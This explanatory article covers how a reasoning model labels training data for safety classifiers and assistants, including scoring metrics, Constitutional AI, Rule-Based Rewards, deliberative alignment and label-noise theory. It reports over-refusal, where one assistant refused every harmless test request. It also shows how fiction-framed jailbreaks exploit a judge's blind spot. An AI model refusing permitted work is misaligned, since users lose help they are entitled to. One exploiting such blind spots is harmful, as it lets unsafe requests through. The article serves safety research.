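# Using a reasoning language model as a judge to label training data for safety fine-tuning

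## Why a large model labels safety data for a smaller one

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. After this first round of training, the model will produce insults, advice on making weapons or encouragement to suicide if the conversation leads there. Developers therefore train it again on a smaller set of chosen examples, a step called fine-tuning. In safety fine-tuning, the examples teach a model to recognise unsafe content or to avoid writing it.

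Developers increasingly use a language model, usually a large reasoning model, to decide which training examples are unsafe. This model, the judge, receives a safety policy (the written rules on which content counts as unsafe) and an item to assess, such as a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer. It writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The verdicts, sometimes with the reasoning, become the training data for a second, usually smaller model, the student.

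In *DT-Guard* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group gathered 1,918,565 prompts and answers from existing safety datasets and had the language model GLM-5.1 label them and write out its reasoning. They filtered out doubtful labels and balanced the categories, which left 811,897 items. They then trained a student model on these items. The student has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. In use, it outputs only the labels, without the reasoning.

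### Two kinds of student

The student in that example is a guard model, a classifier that reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's pending reply and returns a label that the surrounding software acts on. It learns to reproduce the judge's verdicts. The other kind of student is the assistant itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests or answer them carefully. The assistant learns from the verdicts indirectly, because developers use them to choose which answers it should imitate or which of two answers it should prefer.

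Many services use both safety training and guard models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training the company's models to respond safely and then adding classifiers as further layers of protection. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that training alone is not enough because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's training. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) points out that developers can also replace a guard model without changing the assistant, whereas retraining an assistant after release is expensive.

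A wrong label affects a guard model and an assistant differently. If the judge labels a type of harmful request as safe, a guard model trained on its labels may let such requests through, while an assistant may learn to fulfil them. If the judge flags harmless questions, the guard model blocks them and the assistant learns to refuse them.

### Why so many labels

OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier is trained only on examples that people have marked safe or unsafe, without the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the rule is subtle, this takes many examples of both kinds. For example, a question about the dangerous dose of a painkiller may come from a worried parent or from someone planning self-harm, and only the rest of the conversation shows which.

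Training sets for guard models have grown. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard (2025), and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026).

Unsafe material is also rare in ordinary traffic, so labellers have to read many samples to find a few unsafe ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifiers and reports self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, collecting 1,000 such prompts by random sampling would mean reading about 2.5 million. The team reduced this work by using an early version of the classifier to pick out likely or uncertain cases for the labellers. About 40% of the samples it picked broke some rule, compared with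 3.4% of random ones. People still had to read and label every sample it picked, and a policy change can make some of those labels obsolete.

### What human labelling costs

OpenAI launched those classifiers in August 2022, when safety labels came mostly from people, and gave developers who build on its models free access to them (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, OpenAI, 2022). Markov and colleagues report that the labelling took considerable supervision. Vague instructions left labellers to rely on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels confused the model. The team held regular sessions to settle borderline cases, audited samples in each category, and trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, using each to flag suspicious labels in the other half. If more than 30% of an audited portion of the flagged items were wrong, labellers relabelled the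 whole flagged batch.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models labelled videos for less money than professional reviewers, but less accurately. The study comes from Zefr, a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable videos. The reviewers labelled 1,500 videos for $974, or about 65 cents a video, watching at most the first minute of each. Six language models each did the same work for between $25 and $459, and one of the two most accurate cost $28. The reviewers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure explained below that runs from 0 to 1, while the best models scored 0.91. The human score came from a senior colleague's check of a sample, so it may be somewhat too high.

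Labelling toxic text is also hard on the people who do it. Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) revealed that workers in Kenya had labelled the toxic text OpenAI used to make ChatGPT safer. According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023), OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail.

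Social media moderators do similar work. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. A third had distress scores at a level associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing material every day scored more than four points higher, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it less often, which suggests that the material contributes to the distress. The survey cannot show how much of the distress the work causes, because it had no comparison group from other jobs, and half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved.

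In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on moderators in Nairobi who say that working for Meta damaged their mental health. The same month, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described moderators who have lost their jobs to AI and are fighting the decision.

### The 2023 proposal

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is a clear early example of using a general-purpose language model to label content according to a written policy. GPT-4 was then the company's strongest model. Policy experts first write the rules and label a small "golden set" of examples by hand. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the same rules, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguities in the wording and rewrite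 the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. To handle large volumes, a developer could optionally use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model.

OpenAI expected the method to shorten the policy revision cycle from months to hours, make labels more consistent, and reduce the strain on moderators. The method relies on an explicit policy, whereas Constitutional AI, an earlier method, relies mainly on the model's own sense of what is safe, according to OpenAI. The company also warned that a model's judgements may carry biases from its training, and wanted people to keep checking the results. At the time of the post, OpenAI was still studying chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible improvement.

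A weakness of this scheme is that the experts use the same golden set to revise the policy and to check GPT-4's labels. They revise the policy until the labels on those few examples look right, so close agreement at the end is partly a result of the revising. Testing how well the judge labels cases that nobody anticipated requires new examples.

### Why the judge does not do the screening itself

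Training a student model is useful even when a large model can apply a policy directly, because the large model's reasoning takes time and computing power. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and every step of a chain of thought adds tokens before the verdict.

Sai and colleagues timed two guard models of 8 billion parameters on the same type of chip. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, used 289 tokens and 4.4 seconds per query. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a label, used fewer than four tokens and 0.11 seconds. Labeling a million messages one after another on a single chip would therefore take 51 days with GuardReasoner and 31 hours with Llama Guard 3. The gap varies with the models and the hardware. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) puts it at about tenfold, while *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails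 Not Efficient?* (2026), which covers guards that also read images, reports ten seconds versus 68 milliseconds. The reasoning models in the first two comparisons are small, and a large judge would normally need more computing power per token.

Users have to wait for the safety check because it cannot run in the background. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber runs one check before a request reaches the assistant and another before the answer reaches the customer. OpenAI reports the same limit for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models it released to classify content under any policy a developer supplies. These models take too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart to these models, will examine.

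A large judge is more practical for labelling a training set, because it reads each item only once or a few times and nobody is waiting for the answer. The student then handles every message for as long as the service runs. If the labels are good, the student need not be weaker than the judge. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy.

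### How to score a judge

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are reference labels that usually come from human experts. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe according to the gold labels. It correctly flags 900 of these and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 safe ones.

| | Judge says unsafe | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
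| Gold label unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gold label safe | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold labels, here (900 + 8,550) / 10,000, or 94.5%. A judge that called everything safe would still reach 90%. Markov and colleagues found the same problem when they audited their labellers. Most items were harmless, so agreement could be high even if the labellers misjudged the few harmful ones.

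Recall is the share of truly unsafe conversations that the judge flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe conversations that it flags, here 450 of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly unsafe, here 900 of 1,350, or 66.7%. One in three "unsafe" labels is wrong, even though the judge flags only 5% of safe conversations, because safe conversations outnumber unsafe ones nine to one.

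F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9) ≈ 0.77

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two labellers after subtracting what chance alone would give. The judge flags 13.5% of the conversations and the gold labels mark 10% as unsafe. If the judge had scattered its flags at random, the two would still agree on 0.135 × 0.10 + 0.865 × 0.90 = 79.2% of the items. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

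kappa = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of a judge that calls everything safe.

Some of these figures depend on how common unsafe items are. If recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 5%, but only 3.4% of the conversations are unsafe, as in OpenAI's random samples, precision falls to about 39% and kappa to 0.52. Scores from a test set that is half unsafe are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the same judge would raise in ordinary traffic.

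All the measures assume gold labels that were produced independently of the judge. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a project that used Llama Guard 3 to label its training data but deliberately did not use it to label the test set. If the same model had labelled both, the student's scores would have measured its agreement with its teacher, even where the teacher was wrong.

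These measures also don't show what kind of item the judge gets wrong. The scores would be the same whether the 100 unsafe conversations it missed were a random mix or were all requests presented as fiction. In the second case the judge has a blind spot, a kind of item that it nearly always labels wrongly without any sign of doubt, and the student receives 100 examples that teach the same mistake. When human labellers disagree, their disagreement shows that an item is difficult, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time gives no such warning and may attach a persuasive rationale to each verdict. The evidence therefore has to establish how often the judge makes such mistakes and how many of them the student learns.

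## How the labels are made, step by step

Suppose a developer is building a guard model for a general-purpose chatbot and finds this message in the logs: "My gran keeps her sleeping tablets by the bed. How many would be dangerous to take at once?" The writer may be wondering whether to lock the tablets away, or may be thinking of taking them or giving them to someone else. The developer needs to label the message for training, and several choices in that process affect which label it gets.

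### Choosing the items and the judge

Because unsafe messages are rare, developers often start from public collections of prompts. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) sampled 18,901 harmful and harmless prompts from three such collections. Harmless prompts are most useful when they look harmful. If a training set has no harmless questions about overdoses, for example, the student model may learn to flag every message that mentions tablets and danger. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI study by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), included requests that mention harmful material but deserve an answer, such as a request to classify a text.

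The developer can choose a judge by testing candidates on a small set with gold labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* describes such a test. Llama Guard 3 ranked first, although its F1 averaged over the categories was only 0.517. It wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. A smaller version of the model almost never produced the self-harm label. If that version had been the judge, the student's training data would have contained almost no examples labeled as self-harm, the category that the tablet question may belong to.

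### Writing the policy into the prompt

A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard can change the policy by editing the judge's prompt, whereas an ordinary classifier needs retraining, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online safety organisation ROOST, gives advice on wording a policy and choosing its length. In the course notes *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a policy prompt has four parts. For the tablet question, an invented policy might fill them like this:

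| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the message breaks the self-harm and poisoning policy. Reason briefly, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". |
| Definitions | "Harmful amount" means a quantity of a medicine that would injure a person. |
| Criteria | Unsafe: the user asks for a harmful amount and shows no protective purpose. Safe: the user wants to prevent an accident or respond to one. |
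| Examples | Safe: "My toddler swallowed two of these, what should I do?" Unsafe: "How many of these until I don't wake up?" |

Some judges work without a policy. In the Meta study *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked a model to reason briefly about whether a text was safe, then write a line with its final decision. The prompt did not define "safe", so the verdicts depended on the notion of safety the model had learned in training.

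### Breaking the judgement into steps

Given the invented policy, a judge's chain of thought on the tablet question might go through these steps:

1. What the user asks: the number of sleeping tablets that would injure someone.
2. Who could come to harm: the user, the grandmother, or a visitor such as a small child.
3. Which rule applies: the policy forbids giving a harmful amount to a user who shows no protective purpose.
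4. Which exception might apply: the user may want to prevent an accident. The tablets are within easy reach, which would fit that, but the message mentions no child and no worry.
5. Verdict: unsafe.

The label depends on step 4. A judge that takes "by the bed" as a sign of worry will label the message safe, and the policy supports either reading.

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tried to make such steps more thorough in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, a study led from Amazon. They first had a model list the benign and malicious intentions that a request could have. Several copies of the model then took turns correcting and extending the reasoning, and another copy removed steps that were repetitive, deceptive or in conflict with the policy. This took about 35 seconds per prompt on four high-end chips. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reasoning scored 4.27 for faithfulness to the policy,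 compared with 3.85 for reasoning written in a single pass. The score for the final answers barely changed, from 4.85 to 4.91. Another language model gave these scores, so they are weak evidence that people would find the reasoning better.

Li and colleagues used a stricter template. Their models listed everyone a helpful answer might affect, then the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, then the effects of each action. The models rated each effect for likelihood, severity and immediacy. They typically named more than ten affected parties per prompt, which produced 18.5 million ratings and descriptions for the whole set.

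### Reading out the verdict

Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's output. The simplest way is to search the final line for "safe" or "unsafe", which gives a hard label.

A soft label requires a probability. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20 where the verdict belongs, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a soft label of 0.75 unsafe. This method works poorly after a chain of thought, because the reasoning usually includes the conclusion already and the next token just repeats it. The developer can instead run the judge several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the verdicts. If six of eight runs on the tablet question end in "unsafe", the soft label is 0.75, but getting it takes eight times as much compute as a single run.

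### Filtering

Many developers discard labels that look unreliable. Tan and colleagues ran their labelling model eight times on each text and kept only the texts that got the same verdict every time. They would have discarded the tablet question, on which the votes split six to two. This filter left 3,192 examples, which they used to train a smaller safety judge.

A filter of this kind removes items that the judge labels inconsistently, but it keeps every item that the judge gets wrong eight times out of eight. Removing the inconsistent labels may also help only a little. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), a study of general text classification, GPT-4 labelled 1,250 training texts for each task. The researchers then dropped the texts on which its label changed between runs, which left slightly more than 1,000. Student models trained on the filtered sets scored 0.004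 lower on F1 on average than those trained on the full sets. The smaller training sets may have cancelled out some benefit, but the inconsistent labels had clearly done little damage.

Doubtful items can also get their own label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that splits the guard model's training data into two halves. It trains a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then has both label the other half. The strict and loose predictions are used to build a third category, "controversial", for borderline content. The tablet question would probably get this label, so a children's app could block it while a medical service allowed it.

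### Building the training set

The finished dataset pairs each item with the output the student should produce, which may be a label, a rationale and a label, or a full answer. Developers can also reuse existing labels. Li and colleagues took 13,838 jailbreak versions of prompts that their models had already analysed and gave each one the analysis of its plain version. A version of the tablet question rewritten as a scene from a novel would get the same analysis as the original. The method assumes that the jailbreak does not change the right answer.

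The set also needs to be balanced. When Mu and colleagues first trained an assistant on human ratings of answers, it refused every harmless request in their test because too few of the ratings gave a low score to an unnecessary refusal.

### Three jobs for the judge

Papers use the word "judge" for models that do quite different work, and the difference determines whose mistakes the student learns.

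| What the judge does | What it receives | What the student learns from | Where wrong labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the label | Policy and item | The judge's verdict, sometimes with its reasoning | The judge |
| Writes a rationale for an existing label | Item and label | The existing label and the new rationale | Whoever gave the label |
| Compares or scores answers | A prompt and one or more answers | A ranking or score | The judge |

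So far, the tablet question has followed the first row. In the second row, a human labeller has already marked the question as safe, and the judge only explains why. In *GuardReasoner*, for example, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the existing labels and had it write the reasoning steps. Such a rationale is not evidence that the label is right, because the model would also have written one for the opposite label.

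In the third row, the judge sees the question with two draft answers. One gives a number of tablets. The other asks whether anyone has taken some, explains how to get urgent help and suggests locking the rest away. The judge prefers the second answer, without having to decide whether the question itself is unsafe. It may also score each answer separately. Tan and colleagues used both methods in one system, where the judge scored each text separately for safety but compared texts in pairs for quality.

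### Constitutional AI

The best-known early method for labelling safety data with a model, from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), belongs in the third row. The team wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm, so they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had a language model apply them.

The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt, criticised its own answer according to a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model (the judge) chose between them.

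The judge's prompt was a multiple-choice question. It contained the conversation, one principle drawn at random from the 16, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples came before the question. The researchers took the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B), rescaled them to add up to 1, and stored them as a soft label. Drawing a principle at random each time made the preference model trained on the labels more robust than using one principle throughout.

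The researchers labelled one pair of answers for each of 182,831 prompts. People trying to provoke harmful answers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had generated the other 140,335. The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a preference model, which scores any answer. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

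The soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.7 was right about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason before choosing, using the prompt "Let's think step-by-step". The reasoning usually included an explicit choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20–80% helped slightly, but 40–60% helped more, so they used that.

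Clamping labels to the range 0.40–0.60 turns both 0.98 and 0.75 into 0.60. The label still shows which answer the judge preferred, but it shows almost nothing about how strongly. The researchers chose the range based on the quality of the resulting answers, so it may not suit another judge.

Later measurements confirm that reasoning narrows a judge's probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each score. When GPT-4o reasoned first, the average standard deviation of its scores on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging all the scores, weighted by probability, picked the better answer more often than taking the single most likely score. One reason is that the most likely score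 often produces ties. Two answers can both get a 7 even if the judge gives one a much higher chance of an 8.

### Yes/no questions combined into a score

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues objected to this because a company may want particular requests refused in a particular style. Vague instructions to human raters had a similar effect. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

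Rule-Based Rewards replaces one general question about an answer with many specific true-or-false statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and responds only "yes" or "no" to each statement. The probability of "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. The developers' rules then define which combinations of statements make an answer ideal, less good or unacceptable.

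A weighted sum turns these numbers into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is the probability of one statement or of one combination, and each w is a weight. There are about 20 of them for each type of response. To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which one answer should rank higher, they minimised a hinge loss:

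loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness score is 2.0 for the answer that names a number of tablets and 1.2 for the careful one. If the weighted sum adds −1.0 to the first and +1.5 to the second, the totals are 1.0 and 2.7. The careful answer then leads by 1.7, so the loss is zero. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

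People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements in this set correctly and the smallest 43.8%. These figures may be too high because, as with GPT-4's golden set, the researchers tuned and tested the prompts on the same answers. Assistants trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

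Team members compared the final assistants without knowing which one had written each answer. The assistant trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe answers but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The one trained with Rule-Based Rewards gave safe answers 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. An assistant with no safety training at this stage gave safe answers 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of harmless requests, so the safety gain from Rule-Based Rewards looks small in this comparison. The gain was much larger on a set of unsafe prompts from real users, where an automated check found 96.0% of answers acceptable, compared with 69.3% for the assistant without safety training.

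Under this method, each prompt has a category before the grader sees it, and the category determines the right type of response. Choosing the category is the difficult part, because it depends on what the user meant, and small questions about the answer do not determine that. If the tablet question counts as a request about self-harm, the best answer expresses sympathy and declines to give a number, but if it counts as a harmless question, declining is a fault.

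Li and colleagues score prompts with a similar weighted sum. Each possible harm from a helpful answer adds the product of its weights for type of action, likelihood, severity and immediacy to a harmfulness score, and benefits lower the score. They fitted the 28 weights to 500 labelled prompts. The fitted weight for low likelihood was near zero, and a benefit counted for about 8% as much as a comparable harm. The verdict on the tablet question would therefore depend heavily on whether the model rated the likelihood of an overdose as "low" or "medium".

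More recent work also lets the judge choose some of the criteria again. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each question and then assesses the answers against them. It does this several times and combines the results by voting. This suits general questions for which nobody has written rules. When labeling safety data, however, the judge may apply different standards to different items unless the developer gives it a fixed policy.

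### A judge that knows the policy and filters the examples

Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards never show the assistant the rules during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the assistant the policy itself. OpenAI first used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained on safety. Each training prompt has a safety category, and the developers place the policy for that category in the instructions above the prompt. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A judge that can also see the policy then scores the reasoning and the answer, and the developers keep only the high-scoring examples. They remove the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules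 by itself. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to provide the reward.

For the tablet question, the stored reasoning might include the rule on harmful amounts, the fact that the motive is unclear, and a decision to give advice about safe storage and urgent help. The judge only accepts or rejects this example. Nobody has to write an answer by hand, but the same judge is used in both stages, so if it wrongly approves a certain kind of answer, those answers will pass the filter and later be rewarded.

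OpenAI did not publish the policies or the data, but others have since built open versions of the method. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into categories, which gave 41,000 combinations of prompt, category and policy.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, used GPT-4o both to sort prompts and to filter the results, and kept 500 examples. They also tested whether the policy should consist of detailed rules or of one simple rule with example cases. In one set of automated jailbreaks, 38% succeeded against a small Llama model trained on reasoning from detailed rules, compared with 30% when it was trained with example cases. Nearly 80% succeeded against a second model either way, so the advantage varies. Still, the Llama result suggests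 that a few decided cases about medicines might help with the tablet question more than another paragraph of rules.

The filter checks only the training examples, not the behavior the student model already has. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on filtered reasoning from larger models. The students learned to reason about safety but still produced unsafe answers, which resembled the output of the models they started from. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

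### What the student learns from each loss

Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the target. The form of the loss determines how much the student learns from the judge.

For a hard label, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If p is the student's probability that the item is unsafe, then

loss = −log p if the label is "unsafe", and −log(1 − p) if it is "safe"

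If the student gives "unsafe" a probability of p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 when it is "safe". The student learns to give the judge's verdict with as much confidence as possible, even on items where the judge was nearly undecided.

With a soft label q, the loss weighs both outcomes:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

For the tablet question, q is 0.75. The loss is 0.56 at p = 0.75 and rises to 1.16 at p = 0.99, so the student learns to match the judge's degree of doubt. Constitutional AI's preference model learns in a similar way from the difference between two answers' scores. A label of 0.98 pushes that difference towards 3.9, but the clamped label of 0.60 pushes it towards only 0.4, so the assistant has less to gain from an extreme answer.

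If the training set includes rationales, the student learns to write the rationale R and then the verdict y for the item x:

loss = −log P(R, y | x) = −log P(R | x) − log P(y | x, R)

The first term teaches the student to reason as the judge does, and the second teaches it to draw the verdict from that reasoning. A rationale may be hundreds of tokens long and the verdict only one or two, so when the loss is summed over tokens, as is usual, most of it comes from the wording of the reasoning. The student predicts the verdict from the judge's rationale during training, but from its own rationale in use. Deliberative Alignment's fine-tuning stage has the same form, with an answer in place of the verdict.

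When the judge has ranked answers, developers can train the assistant directly on pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b,

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(a | x) / P₀(a | x)) − log(P(b | x) / P₀(b | x))])

Here P is the probability that the student assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the student before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model. At the start, the two ratios are equal and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

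So the student learns which of two answers to favour, and the result depends on how the developers choose the pairs. Tan and colleagues took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts from each group. Kumarage and colleagues used an additional model to make the reasoning go wrong, so that the rejected examples would be clearly worse. If both answers to the tablet question name a dangerous dose and one merely adds a warning, DPO still trains the assistant to prefer the one with the warning.

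## What theory says about learning from wrong labels

The judge in the worked example mislabels 550 of its 10,000 conversations, missing 100 unsafe ones and flagging 450 safe ones. A student trained on those labels may repeat the mistakes or avoid nearly all of them, depending mainly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn. Researchers studied this question long before language models existed, often with human labellers or medical tests in mind.

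### Errors that fall at random

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the basic model of random label noise. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. The official sometimes misses a hidden stash, or arrests an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in their luggage. In the model, every label flips with the same probability τ, whatever the traveller looks like. The official then chooses, from a list of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

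Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong:

disagreement = d(1 − τ) + (1 − d)τ = τ + d(1 − 2τ)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share τ of the labels. If τ is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so with enough examples the correct rule will be the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. More noise narrows this gap, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2τ)². That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels flip and 25 when 40% do, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

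Angluin and Laird contrast random label errors with malicious errors, where an adversary chooses which examples to corrupt and how. They cite Kearns and Li's result that, for a wide class of rules, no method can guarantee success if the adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the error the learner will accept. A developer who would accept 5% error could therefore cope with random flips in almost half the labels, but not with malicious errors in 5% of the examples. A judge's errors fit neither case, because no adversary chooses them but they are not random either.

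The same result has a form that suits a student which outputs probabilities. Let η be the probability that an item with certain features is truly unsafe, and η̃ the probability that its label is "unsafe". With random flips,

η̃ = (1 − τ)η + τ(1 − η), so η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(η − ½)

If τ is below one half, the last equation implies that an item is more likely than not to have the label "unsafe" exactly when it is probably unsafe, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) explains. A student that learns these label probabilities and flags everything above 50% draws the boundary in the right place.

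Safety judges rarely err equally often in both directions. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied class-conditional noise, which has one flip rate for each true label. If the judge misses a share m of unsafe items and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones,

η̃ = (1 − m)η + f(1 − η)

As long as m + f is below 1, items that are more likely to be unsafe still get the label "unsafe" more often, but the boundary moves from ½ to (½ − f)/(1 − m − f), and the student flags an item only if η exceeds it. For the judge in the worked example, with m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the boundary is 0.53, close to the correct 0.50. If a judge missed 40% of unsafe items and never flagged a safe one, the boundary would be 0.83, and the student would let through items with an 80% chance of being unsafe.

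A developer who knows the two rates can undo the shift by setting the flagging threshold to (1 − m + f)/2 instead of one half, which gives 0.475 for the first judge and 0.30 for the second. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training. On artificial data, their methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

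These guarantees assume plenty of examples and a student model flexible enough to represent the right boundary. If the student can represent only straight boundaries, training it with common losses can give results little better than guessing, even when the labels are flipped purely at random.

### Errors that depend on the content

Suppose the 1,000 unsafe conversations in the worked example fall into ten categories of 100 each, and one category consists of harmful requests presented as fiction. Judge A misses ten conversations in every category. Judge B misses all 100 requests presented as fiction and no others. Each judge also flags 450 safe conversations at random.

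| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional requests missed | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Other unsafe conversations missed | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Judge's accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Judge's kappa | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ideal student's accuracy | 100% | 99% |
| Ideal student's recall on fictional requests | 100% | 0% |

The ideal student in the table can tell the kinds of conversation apart and has enough examples to learn how often each kind gets each label. Judge A labels 90% of fictional requests and 5% of ordinary safe conversations "unsafe", so the student learns to flag every fictional request and no ordinary safe conversations. It makes no mistakes, although 5.5% of its training labels were wrong.

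Judge B's student learns to treat fictional requests as safe. It avoids the judge's scattered errors but fully copies its blind spot for fiction. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, well above the judge's 94.5%, so a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that training had improved on the judge. The 1% error rate will also hold only if users keep behaving as they did when the developer collected the data, and they will use fiction more once they notice that it gets through.

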